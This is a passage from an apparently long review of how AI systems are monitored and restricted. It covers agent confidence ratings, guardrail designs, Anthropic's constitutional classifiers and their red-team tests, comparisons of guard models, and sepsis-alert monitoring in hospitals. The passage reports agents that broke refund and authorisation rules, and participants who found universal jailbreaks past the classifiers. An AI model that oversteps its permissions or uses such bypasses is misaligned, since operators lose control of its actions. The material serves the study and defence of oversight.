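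SelfOracle avoids this problem by setting its threshold from normal driving alone. This controls the false-alarm rate as long as normal driving stays the same, but it doesn't control the rate of missed failures. A developer could also tune the threshold on past failures, but a monitor tuned on failures in fog might still miss those caused by low winter sun.

Simulations can also simplify what happens after the alarm. In the pedestrian experiment, the car stopped instantly when the monitor raised an alarm. A real car would travel several more metres while the monitor processed the image, and further while braking, so some of the collisions prevented in the simulation might still happen on a road. Warning earlier would give the car more time to stop, but the monitor would usually have to raise alarms on weaker evidence.

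None of the driving and landing results above includes a person's response to an alarm. A driver has to notice the warning, look up, understand the danger and take control, and alert fatigue may delay or prevent this. A simulation that counts every correct alarm as a success therefore estimates the most the monitor could achieve with a human driver.

### Wrong answers from language models and agents

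A language model can rate its own confidence in words or numbers, which a monitor can easily read. Rabanser and colleagues tested how informative these ratings are for AI agents, using 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks that involve browsing and handling files, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. After each task, the agent rated its confidence that it had succeeded.

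The researchers measured the calibration of these ratings and their discrimination, meaning how well they separate successes from failures. To measure discrimination, they paired every success with every failure and counted how often the success had the higher rating. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless to a monitor because they are the same for successes and failures.

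Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than earlier ones. Both decline somewhat on GAIA's harder tasks, where a warning would be most useful. A company could therefore use a modern agent's ratings to estimate how many of its tasks will fail without being able to tell which ones.

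Mistakes in the benchmark can distort such results, because an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks in τ-bench's airline set, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. The agents' ratings looked considerably better on these tasks.

A monitor can also examine what an agent does. One way is to compare its steps with those of earlier runs:

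1. Record the steps of a normal run, such as find the booking, check the customer's identity, check the fare rules and issue the refund.
2. Record the steps of the new run.
3. Count the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one list into the other.
4. Divide by the length of the longer list, and raise an alarm if the result is too high.

Rabanser and colleagues use this calculation to measure how consistently agents behave, but a monitor could use it too. A run that skips the identity check differs from the normal one by one step in four, or 0.25, and a run that harmlessly looks up the booking twice differs by one step in five, or 0.2. The scores are nearly the same, although only the first run is dangerous. Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents repeating a task tend to choose similar kinds of action, but in varying order. An alarm for every unusual order would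 therefore interrupt many normal runs.

Explicit rules are better suited to this example. For τ-bench, the researchers wrote rules against changing a booking without authorisation, charging or refunding the wrong amount, skipping the identity check and letting customers talk the agent out of company policy. After each run, a language model read the full record and listed the violations. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common, and the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones. The researchers acknowledge that the judging model has reliability problems. It also worked from complete records, whereas a live monitor would have to recognise a wrong refund before the agent issued it.

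Schirmer and colleagues tested monitors that can stop a language model partway through an answer, but there is little research on whether agents keep working properly over months of use. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, mapped 262 papers on validating agents and similar systems. They classed 105 as mainly about how well the systems behave on tasks, and only 14 as mainly about whether their performance lasts as memory, software and working conditions change. One person screened the papers, and the team did not assess their quality. Since 80% of the papers date from 2025 or 2026, few researchers have had time to follow an agent for long.

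## Experiments on restricting what language models receive and produce

Guardrails check what a language model receives and produces, and they block, change or redirect whatever fails. Software can check some properties exactly, such as whether an amount is a number, but it can only estimate others, such as whether a text is harmful or untrue. Evidence that guardrails work for the estimated properties has to come from experiments.

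### One request through a guarded system

Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI assistant for a refund. A fully guarded system might handle the message like this:

1. An input classifier scores how likely the message is to ask for something harmful.
2. The model writes a reply and proposes a tool call, an instruction to other software, which in this case would refund the booking.
3. An output classifier scores the reply as the model writes it.
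4. A format check confirms that the tool call contains a booking number and an amount.
5. A permission check confirms that the assistant may issue refunds, that the booking belongs to this customer and that the amount is at most €200.

The right response to a failed check depends on what went wrong. The system refuses a harmful request. If the reply contains another passenger's passport number, the system can mask the number and send the rest. If the refund amount is missing, the model can try again. A refund of €900 may be legitimate, so the system refers it to an employee.

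Every check can also stop a harmless request. If five checks each wrongly stop 1% of harmless requests, independently of one another, together they stop about 4.9% (1 − 0.99^5). Retries add delay and computation, and referrals take staff time.

### Rules, classifiers and judges

The simplest guardrail is a written rule, such as a pattern that matches passport numbers. Rules are fast and predictable, but those based on word lists are too crude to detect harmful text.

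Developers train classifiers on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. A classifier, often a small language model itself, gives each text a score, and the developers choose the threshold for blocking. Developers who lack training examples can instead give a general-purpose language model written instructions for judging each text. This judge is quick to set up and easy to change, but it usually costs more per check than a classifier and may make the same mistakes as the model it is checking.

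### Formats and permissions

Constrained decoding enforces a format while the model is writing. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every candidate. Constrained decoding gives zero probability to any token that would break the format and rescales the other probabilities to add up to 100%.

Suppose the format has a field for whether a ticket is refundable, and the field accepts only "yes" or "no". Without this constraint, the model would write "unclear" with a probability of 70%, "yes" with 20% and "no" with 10%. With it, the model writes "yes" with 67% and "no" with 33%. The output is always valid, but the constraint has turned an uncertain answer into a definite one that may well be wrong. Developers can avoid this by accepting "unclear" as a third value and referring those cases to a person.

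The method guarantees valid output by construction, so nobody needs to estimate statistically how often the output is valid. As with the shields around physical controllers, the guarantee holds however badly the model behaves, provided the software is correct and the model finishes its answer before reaching a length limit.

An allow-list names the tools that an agent may use and the limits on each. Separate software must hold the list and carry out the tool calls so that the agent can't edit or bypass the list. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but giving the agent no more authority than an untrusted account. They argue that training can encourage an agent to follow its instructions, but that permissions and checks it can't waive must also enforce them. They did not test this design.

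Xu and others (2026) experimented on groups of agents that delegate work to one another. In some hierarchies, agents violated their authorisation more often the further down they passed a task, even where they completed more tasks. Counting only completed tasks would have made those groups look like an improvement. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) cites RoboGuard, a guard for robots controlled by language models, which reduced the execution of unsafe plans by 97.5%. That figure doesn't show how many safe plans the guard stopped.

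An exact check also fails in a different way from a classifier. If an agent gets a €300 refund past a €200 limit, the software has a bug, and fixing it blocks every such refund. A classifier can miss a harmful request without any bug, and its developers can only try to make such misses rarer. But a €150 refund to a passenger who is owed nothing passes every check in the example, and a permission check could stop it only by looking up how much the passenger is owed.

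### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published unusually detailed tests of a guardrail that relies on judgement. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe classifiers meant to keep people from using a language model to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past the safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. The researchers are less concerned about a jailbreak that works only once, because a non-expert would need many correct answers to build such a weapon.

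The company built the classifiers in these steps:

1. Write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted, for example, and helping someone acquire restricted ones is forbidden.
2. Have a language model without safety training write questions and answers for every category, and discard any in which it refused.
3. Vary the examples by translating them, rewording them and imitating known attacks.
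4. Add harmless text from other sources.
5. Train one classifier on the inputs and another on the outputs.

A classifier trained only on examples of forbidden chemistry could learn to block chemistry in general, and Sharma and colleagues found that the list of permitted content was essential for limiting wrong refusals. To cover a new danger, the company can change the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

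After every token, the output classifier estimates whether the whole answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. This lets users read the answer as it appears. Answers in a sample of real traffic averaged about 600 tokens, so users of a model that writes 50 tokens a second would wait about 12 seconds if the classifier checked only complete answers. However, part of a harmful answer can appear before the classifier reacts. Among 10,000 answers to automated attacks, Sharma and colleagues found 117 that were already harmful when the classifier stopped them.

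### Testing the first version

The researchers first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 by getting the guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions. A language model graded each answer against an unguarded model's answers, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as high. In an estimated 4,700 hours, nobody got the guarded model to answer all ten questions with a single approach.

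The prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so it was of no practical use. A filter that refuses this much can resist attacks much more easily. The test also showed that the software around the classifiers sometimes let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the output. One participant seemed to have succeeded until the researchers discovered this fault.

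The researchers tried a sample of the participants' prompts on different versions of the system to see what each part contributed. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against the normal model. Adding the input classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

An improved version used smaller classifiers and a much longer list of permitted content, and it covered only chemical weapons. The success rate of computer-generated attacks fell from 86% to 4.4%. The researchers used their own collection of attacks to help set the thresholds, so the classifiers may perform somewhat worse on unfamiliar ones. The classifiers increased the computation needed by 23.7%. A Claude model that judged texts from written instructions alone stopped fewer attacks, refused more ordinary requests and used more computation.

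Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. Anthropic's accompanying post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that this increase was not statistically significant. The refusal rate depends heavily on how much the list forbids. With the prototype's list, which covered more than chemical weapons, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic. It also raised refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions, so the added refusals mostly affect people with a legitimate interest in the subject.

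In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system that used classifiers to block questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight test questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Determined users can therefore defeat the classifiers, though Anthropic points out that it left them unchanged all week and that an automatic grader told participants whether they had succeeded, which a real attacker wouldn't know.

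### Can a leaky filter still help?

Sharma and colleagues offer a simplified calculation to show that it can. Suppose a dangerous project has 50 steps, and all of them must succeed. Someone with an unguarded model completes each step with a probability of 95%, so the whole project succeeds with a probability of 0.95^50, or about 8%. With the filter in place, the person gets a full answer for 60% of the steps and a partial answer for the rest, and a partial answer leads to success half the time. The probability per step is then

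0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77,

and 0.77^50 is about two in a million.

The reduction is this large because the calculation assumes that each step gets only one attempt. If the person could try every step twice, with independent results, the project would succeed about 6.6% of the time with the filter and 88% without it, so the filter would make success about 13 times less likely instead of tens of thousands of times. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real people could recover from some errors by asking again, and they present the calculation only as an illustration.

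### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried to make the system harder to defeat and reduce the compute it uses. They replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. The same sentence can be harmless after one question and dangerous after another, and a classifier that reads only the answer can't distinguish the two cases.

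The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the earlier pair, so the researchers put a less compute-intensive classifier in front of it. This first classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the exchange classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flagged exchange only gets a second check.

The final design replaces the lightweight classifier with a probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activity. The model has already computed this activity, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one publicly available model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

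Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is hard because each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. A harmful answer may begin like a harmless one, and ordinary training would push the probe's score towards 50% on that shared beginning. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the passages that the probe rated most harmful. They also averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't stop an answer.

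In use, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier, and the system combined both scores in a final decision. Errors were less correlated between the probe and the classifier than between two classifiers, as one would expect from components that use different information. On its own, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

The table compares the four designs. A serious success means an attacker got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each scoring at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer. Cost is relative to the separate classifiers.

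| Design | Serious successes | Attempts | Cost | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and clear. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at about 1%. The gain in protection is less certain, because the counts are so small. One success in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the 0.019 per thousand measured for the oldest design. The guarded models also differed between rounds, and the questions and rewards changed between some rounds. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two classifiers in sequence,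 but experts outside it did, with substantial effort.

Refusals fell by about a third in the 2026 comparison, from 0.073% of traffic under the old design to 0.05%, though the final design flagged more than the one before it. Anthropic describes a drop of 87%, which comes from Cunningham and colleagues' contrast of the new rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025. That older figure was based on about 19 conversations and a different version of the system.

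Anthropic also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries flagged. Some flagged queries may have been harmful, so the rate of wrong refusals could be lower. The figure comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on it. The review by Naveed and colleagues showed that even this much live evidence is unusual. However, the flag rate doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the classifiers missed.

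### Guard models on unfamiliar prompts

Companies that don't build their own classifiers can use a ready-made guard model. Young, at the University of Nevada, compared ten of them on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 85.3% of the prompts correctly. Its accuracy was 91.0% on prompts from public collections but only 33.8% on the 145 prompts that were new to this study.

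Young suspects that guard models learned from the public prompts during training. That may explain part of the gap between their scores on the public and new prompts, but the two sets also differed in difficulty. The public set included hundreds of harmless everyday conversations, which a guard can easily recognize as safe. The new set included 135 harmful prompts, many of them deliberately subtle. Testing guards on new prompts as difficult as the public ones would separate the two explanations. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had a gap of only 6.5 points, although a guard that did equally badly on both sets would also have a small gap.

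*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme case. One widely used detector had a perfect score on a public test that overlapped with public data, and a score of zero on 200 examples that it had not seen before. The score is F1, which combines the share of harmful items that a guard catches (recall, R) with the share of its flags that are correct (precision, P):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A score of zero means the detector caught no harmful items. Memorisation is one explanation, but the detector's makers may also have built it for a different kind of attack.

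In Young's test, the models in Meta's LlamaGuard family accepted 97–99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5–21.8% of harmful ones. A company that tracked only complaints about wrong refusals would miss this weakness. Two other guards sometimes wrote harmful content instead of giving a verdict. Constrained decoding could prevent this by limiting a guard's output to "safe" or "unsafe".

### Different fields, different results

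A guard that works on social media may be nearly useless in banking. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on examples drawn from more than 150 policy documents in eight fields. The table gives the F1 scores of four of them, multiplied by 100.

| Guard | Private messaging | Data protection | Finance | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71.1 | 78.2 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 85.0 |
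| WildGuard | 76.0 | 66.4 | 86.5 | 76.4 | 80.2 |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 62.1 | 6.0 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 83.5 |
| Azure Content Safety | 20.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 3.3 |

Low scores don't necessarily mean poor engineering, since a filter built to find hate and violence isn't designed to recognise insider trading. But a company that buys such a filter could be badly wrong to assume it covers "harmful content" in general. Kang and colleagues also found that newer versions of a guard covered more kinds of risk but sometimes did worse on common ones, and that larger models weren't always better. Language models wrote the test examples, and two of the researchers also work for Virtue AI, an AI security company, so the comparison isn't fully independent.

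### Languages

Many guards do worse outside English, though the better recent ones lose little. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares F1 scores on model answers in several languages.

| Guard | English | Chinese | Japanese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (strict setting) | 78.4 | 76.6 | 76.9 | 77.2 |
| WildGuard | 74.5 | 70.8 | 68.0 | 44.4 |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 66.4 | 56.0 | 49.6 | 46.8 |

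*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) finds a similar pattern for users' prompts. The score of Google's ShieldGemma-9B drops from 56.6 in English to 40.5 in Arabic, and that of Qwen3Guard-8B drops from 89.8 to 85.9. *SEALGuard* (2025) reports weaker protection in nine Southeast Asian languages. Training data seem to explain much of the difference. In *CultureGuard* (2025), a guard trained on several languages averaged 81.69, while an English-trained guard built on the same base model averaged 64.22. All four works present their developers' own guards, so the developers had an interest in showing that older guards fall short.

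Guards that catch about the same amount of harm can differ greatly in how much harmless text they block. *Exstill* (2026) tested guards on 72,229 items in six languages. Its developers' guard flagged 9.8% of harmless content, while a rival with nearly the same F1 on harmful content flagged more than twice as much. Neither figure predicts how often ordinary users would be refused, because safety tests often include harmless items chosen to look suspicious.

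Models' refusals also vary by language, even without a separate guard. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that models generally resisted attacks less well outside English. In Kiswahili, two models differed by up to 31 percentage points. Wrong refusals can be just as uneven. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to four models in nine languages. GPT-4o refused only 0.44% of them, or about 16 of 3,600. If each language had the same number of questions, 14 of those 16 were in Zulu and Swahili, and none were in English.

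## Measurements from systems in operation

Laboratory experiments can't show how a system performs once people depend on it. Researchers have measured some systems in operation, but they mostly tested the AI system itself rather than its monitors and restrictions. The most thoroughly studied example is a model that warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

### The Epic sepsis model at one hospital

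Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic patient records, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They set the threshold at a score of 6, which is within the range Epic recommends, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The table is calculated from their reported totals.

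| | Alert | No alert | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Sepsis occurred in about 5% of stays without an alert, so it was a little more than twice as likely in stays with one.

Doctors recognise many cases without help, so the researchers also counted the patients flagged by the model who had not received antibiotics in time. There were 183, or one for every 38 stays with an alert that staff would have had to look into.

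The model's discrimination was 0.63, meaning that it scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it in 63% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Epic had reported a substantially better figure. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a member of the Michigan team as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes to define sepsis, which he considered imprecise. A billing code records that a patient had sepsis during a stay but does not reliably show when it began. A test based on such codes can therefore count an alert as correct even if it came after treatment had started.

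Later research at Michigan found that the model's accuracy was no better than chance when it had only the data from before patients received tests or treatment (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). One of the model's inputs was whether the patient was on antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model's predictions partly reflected the doctor's judgement.

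All these results are about the AI system. The validation appeared three years after the model's release. A hospital that had compared alerts with later diagnoses from the start could have noticed the problem much sooner.

### Switching the alerts off in 2020

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital stopped using the sepsis model's alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to false alerts during the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic brought in many patients with viral fevers, which changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The hospital's clinical AI committee, chaired by one of the letter's authors, made the decision.

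*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted sepsis alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case, counting at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week beginning | Patients per day | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
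| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which explains part of the rise in the share of patients with an alert. But having fewer healthy patients can't increase the number of alerts. That number rose by 43% in the six weeks around the first case, so more patients than before must have had high scores.

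The alert counts show that the workload grew, but not that the model became less accurate. Finlayson and colleagues call the extra alerts spurious, but Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. They point out that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the alerts may have been for patients who were in danger. Even a correct alert could be unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

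In this case, nurses served as the failure monitor. Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient because nurses said there were too many. A simple automatic monitor on the share of patients with an alert might have reacted earlier. Across the 24 hospitals, this share had stayed at 9% or 10% for eight weeks, then reached 15% two weeks after the first case. The number of alerts would have been a slower signal because the number of patients was falling. The average hides differences between hospitals. The share varied more among smaller ones, where an alarm would have been harder to interpret.

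Staff notice excessive alerts much more easily than missing ones. A patient the model misses looks like any other patient whose doctors recognised sepsis late, so nobody may think to blame the software. Recalls and adverse-event reports on medical devices have the same weakness, because they depend on somebody noticing harm and connecting it to the device. The Food and Drug Administration listed 692 AI-enabled devices when Andersen and others reviewed clinical monitoring in 2024, and a listed device with no reported problems may be reliable or may not have been checked.

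### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and hospitals can adjust it with their own past records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, according to Epic, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the new and old versions of the model on the same patients, across 227,091 visits at four health systems. Staff received alerts from the new version, while the old version calculated scores without sending alerts. The new version performed better at every site, with discrimination ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

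The table shows the results at each site with the threshold set to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis. The last column gives the lift, which is the share of alerts that were true divided by the share of patients with sepsis. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, describe lift as a way to compare alerts when the condition becomes more or less common.

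| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Discrimination | Threshold | True alerts | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 3 |
| Oregon Health & Science | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 4 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 7 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 11 |

An alert at MetroHealth was more likely to be false than one in Oregon, but only because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. An alert raised the likelihood of sepsis elevenfold there, compared with fourfold in Oregon. A monitor that tracked only the share of true alerts would rate the model worse at MetroHealth, even though the model was better there at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it.

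The thresholds differ so much that one hospital can't safely copy another's. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases at Michigan, and Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer there. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend that each hospital validate the model locally. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the original version also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients.

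The 60% figure excludes some patients. In the first hour after arrival, the new version needs a blood count result to give a reliable score, and the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour before they had this result. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the alerts reached about 42% of all cases there (60% of the remaining 70%). This input restriction prevents unreliable scores, but it leaves some of the patients who become ill fastest without a warning.

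True alerts typically came 1.9 to 10.3 hours before patients met the criteria for sepsis, depending on the site. They came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics. That leaves time to examine a patient, but staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. Suppressing repeated alerts for eight hours would reduce the total considerably but would not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

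### One score per patient or every score

A sepsis model's measured performance also depends on what researchers count as a prediction. A patient who stays for two days receives nearly 200 scores. Most studies use only the highest score before sepsis begins, or the highest of the whole stay if the patient never develops sepsis. A nurse has to respond to the current score without knowing whether a higher one will follow.

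In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods using the new version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays. Discrimination was 0.86 with one score per patient but only 0.62 when every score counted. The share of alerts that were true fell from 14.5% to 4%, so the number of false alerts for each true one rose from about six to 24.

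Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop at their four sites. When they counted every score and asked whether sepsis would occur at any time during the stay, discrimination was between 0.72 and 0.83. Tuttle and colleagues' study is a preprint and has not yet had formal peer review. Both studies found a drop, however, so a hospital that wants to predict its nurses' workload should count every alert they receive.

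### How models age

A model may perform badly from the start, as Epic's first version did, or it may become worse with time. To study ageing, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, used 32 sets of stored data covering weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. They trained four common types of model on each, which gave 128 combinations. Then they imitated releasing and using the models:

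1. Choose a release date at random and train the model on the year of data before it.
2. Choose a random number of days after release.
3. Measure the model's average squared error on data from that later date.
4. Divide it by the error at the time of training.

If the average squared error was 4 at release and is 6 a year later, the relative error is 1.5. The researchers repeated this 20,000 times to see how the error changes with a model's age.

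Performance declined with age in 91% of the combinations. The researchers had chosen data without abrupt changes and models that were fairly accurate at release, so neither a sudden change in the data nor poor initial accuracy explains the decline. Some models declined gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed quickly. In others, the typical error stayed low but the worst errors grew, which an average would not show.

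The type of model mattered as much as the data. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year and then began to decline, while a simple linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. In other cases, the data drifted considerably without hurting the model's performance. This is further evidence against treating every input change as a failure or assuming that a model is safe because its inputs look stable.

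The 91% figure counts every combination in which performance declined, however small the decline. The study simulated releases with stored data, and nobody used these models to make decisions. All four model types predict a number from a table of data, so the figure can't be applied to language models. The study tested AI systems, not monitors, but it suggests that a monitor should track the spread of errors as well as their average.

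Retraining, the usual remedy, also requires a new check. In the models of hospital waiting times, the effect of a patient's age on the prediction changed with the training date and at some dates reversed. A hospital that retrained the model each quarter could therefore get one that treats older patients differently from the version it had tested for fairness.

Medical studies suggest that a model's performance can decline only modestly as it ages. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, a study of intensive-care records, tested a sepsis model trained on data from 2008–2010 on patients from 2017–2019. Among 100 patients, of whom 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had with patients from 2008–2010. Using a technique meant to adapt the model to newer patients led to about as many missed cases as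 simply training a model on data up to 2016.

Live measurements can also make a model appear to have degraded when it hasn't. In *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, a model that predicts death after surgery had slightly lower discrimination in real-time use than in its original test. But the original test included both inpatients and outpatients, while the live test covered only inpatients. Outpatients rarely die after surgery, so a model can easily give them low scores. Leaving them out would probably lower discrimination even on the day of release.

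### Checks on incoming data

Some failures start in the data. A schema check is an input restriction designed to catch these failures by comparing incoming data with a schema, a written description of what the data should look like. For a sepsis model, the schema might require body temperature to be a number between 25 and 45 and to be missing for at most 5% of patients.

Engineers at Google described such a system in 2019 in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*. Naveed and colleagues present its successor, TensorFlow Data Validation, as an example of mature technology. It learns a schema from existing data, calculates statistics on each new batch, and reports anomalies where the statistics don't match the schema. If a hospital switches its thermometers from Celsius to Fahrenheit, a normal temperature of 37 becomes 98.6, and the check flags it. An engineer then converts the values or, if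 the change is legitimate and the model can handle it, updates the schema.

Finlayson and colleagues list changes that can harm a clinical model, and schema checks would detect only some of them. A check would flag the unknown codes that appear when hospitals adopt a new set of diagnosis codes. With a more sensitive blood test for heart damage, the results may still fall within the permitted range even though doctors now interpret them differently, so the check would accept them. It would also have accepted the fevers of COVID-19 patients, because 39°C is a valid temperature.

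To cover such changes, a hospital has to combine data checks with measurements of the model's accuracy. *Validation is not enough* does this for clinical AI systems after release. It tracks missing inputs and data delays along with discrimination and calibration, and it keeps the alert thresholds from release unchanged so that a new threshold can't hide a decline.

### Live tests of the monitors themselves

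Naveed and colleagues identified nine live evaluations of monitoring, six by companies and three by academic researchers. Their examples include AlerTiger, which monitors the health of AI models at LinkedIn; Data Sentinel, a platform for validating data; and a framework for running models in government. They also cite Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic reports that the 2026 version flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

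Suppliers publish other self-reported figures that are harder to interpret. Sentry, which sells monitoring software, says that more than 600 engineers at Anthropic use its product, that productivity rose by 10–15%, and that users resolve incidents 20–30% faster. Naveed and colleagues class these figures as claims without a formal evaluation.

Even a careful company may find missed failures harder to measure than false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks a firm's models every day and raises 40 alarms in a year. Engineers investigate them all and confirm 30, or 75%. That percentage doesn't account for failures in the 10,000 daily checks that raised no alarm. If the engineers examine 200 of these checks at random and find two failures, the monitor probably missed about 100 and caught only 30 of 130. With just two failures in the sample, the true number missed could be anywhere from about 12 to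 360. A precise estimate would require the engineers to examine thousands of these checks.

Andersen and colleagues found 39 sources on methods for monitoring the performance of clinical AI. Two thirds were opinion papers, narrative reviews or simulations, and nine reported testing or using a method in a clinic. The reviewers requested missing details about four papers and received one reply. They excluded two of these papers because it was unclear which measures or statistics the monitoring used.

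Some newer models have a built-in restriction. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes one such model, COMPOSER. To reduce false alarms, it labels a patient "indeterminate" instead of giving a score when the data are unfamiliar, for example because they contain errors or gaps. Wong and colleagues note that COMPOSER's reported performance is generally better than that of Epic's new version. This compares whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the restriction contributed. To measure that, researchers would need to run COMPOSER with and without the restriction, and report how many patients with sepsis COMPOSER labels indeterminate.

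### Answers that arrive late

Evaluating a model in use requires correct answers, which in medicine may take a long time to arrive. If a model predicts death within 30 days, evaluators must wait the full 30 days to confirm that a patient survived. A decline in performance that starts on 1 March can't appear in complete results before the end of the month, and a monitor then needs enough cases to distinguish the decline from chance.

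Andersen and colleagues divide monitoring methods into those that measure performance directly and those that look for signs of risk, such as changes in the inputs or in the distribution of scores. The indirect methods can give earlier warnings because they don't require knowing the correct answers. But the reviewers consider the relationship between these signs and actual performance highly unpredictable, so a hospital might investigate a harmless change or ignore a harmful one. Using both makes sense because the direct measurements show over time which early warnings deserve attention.

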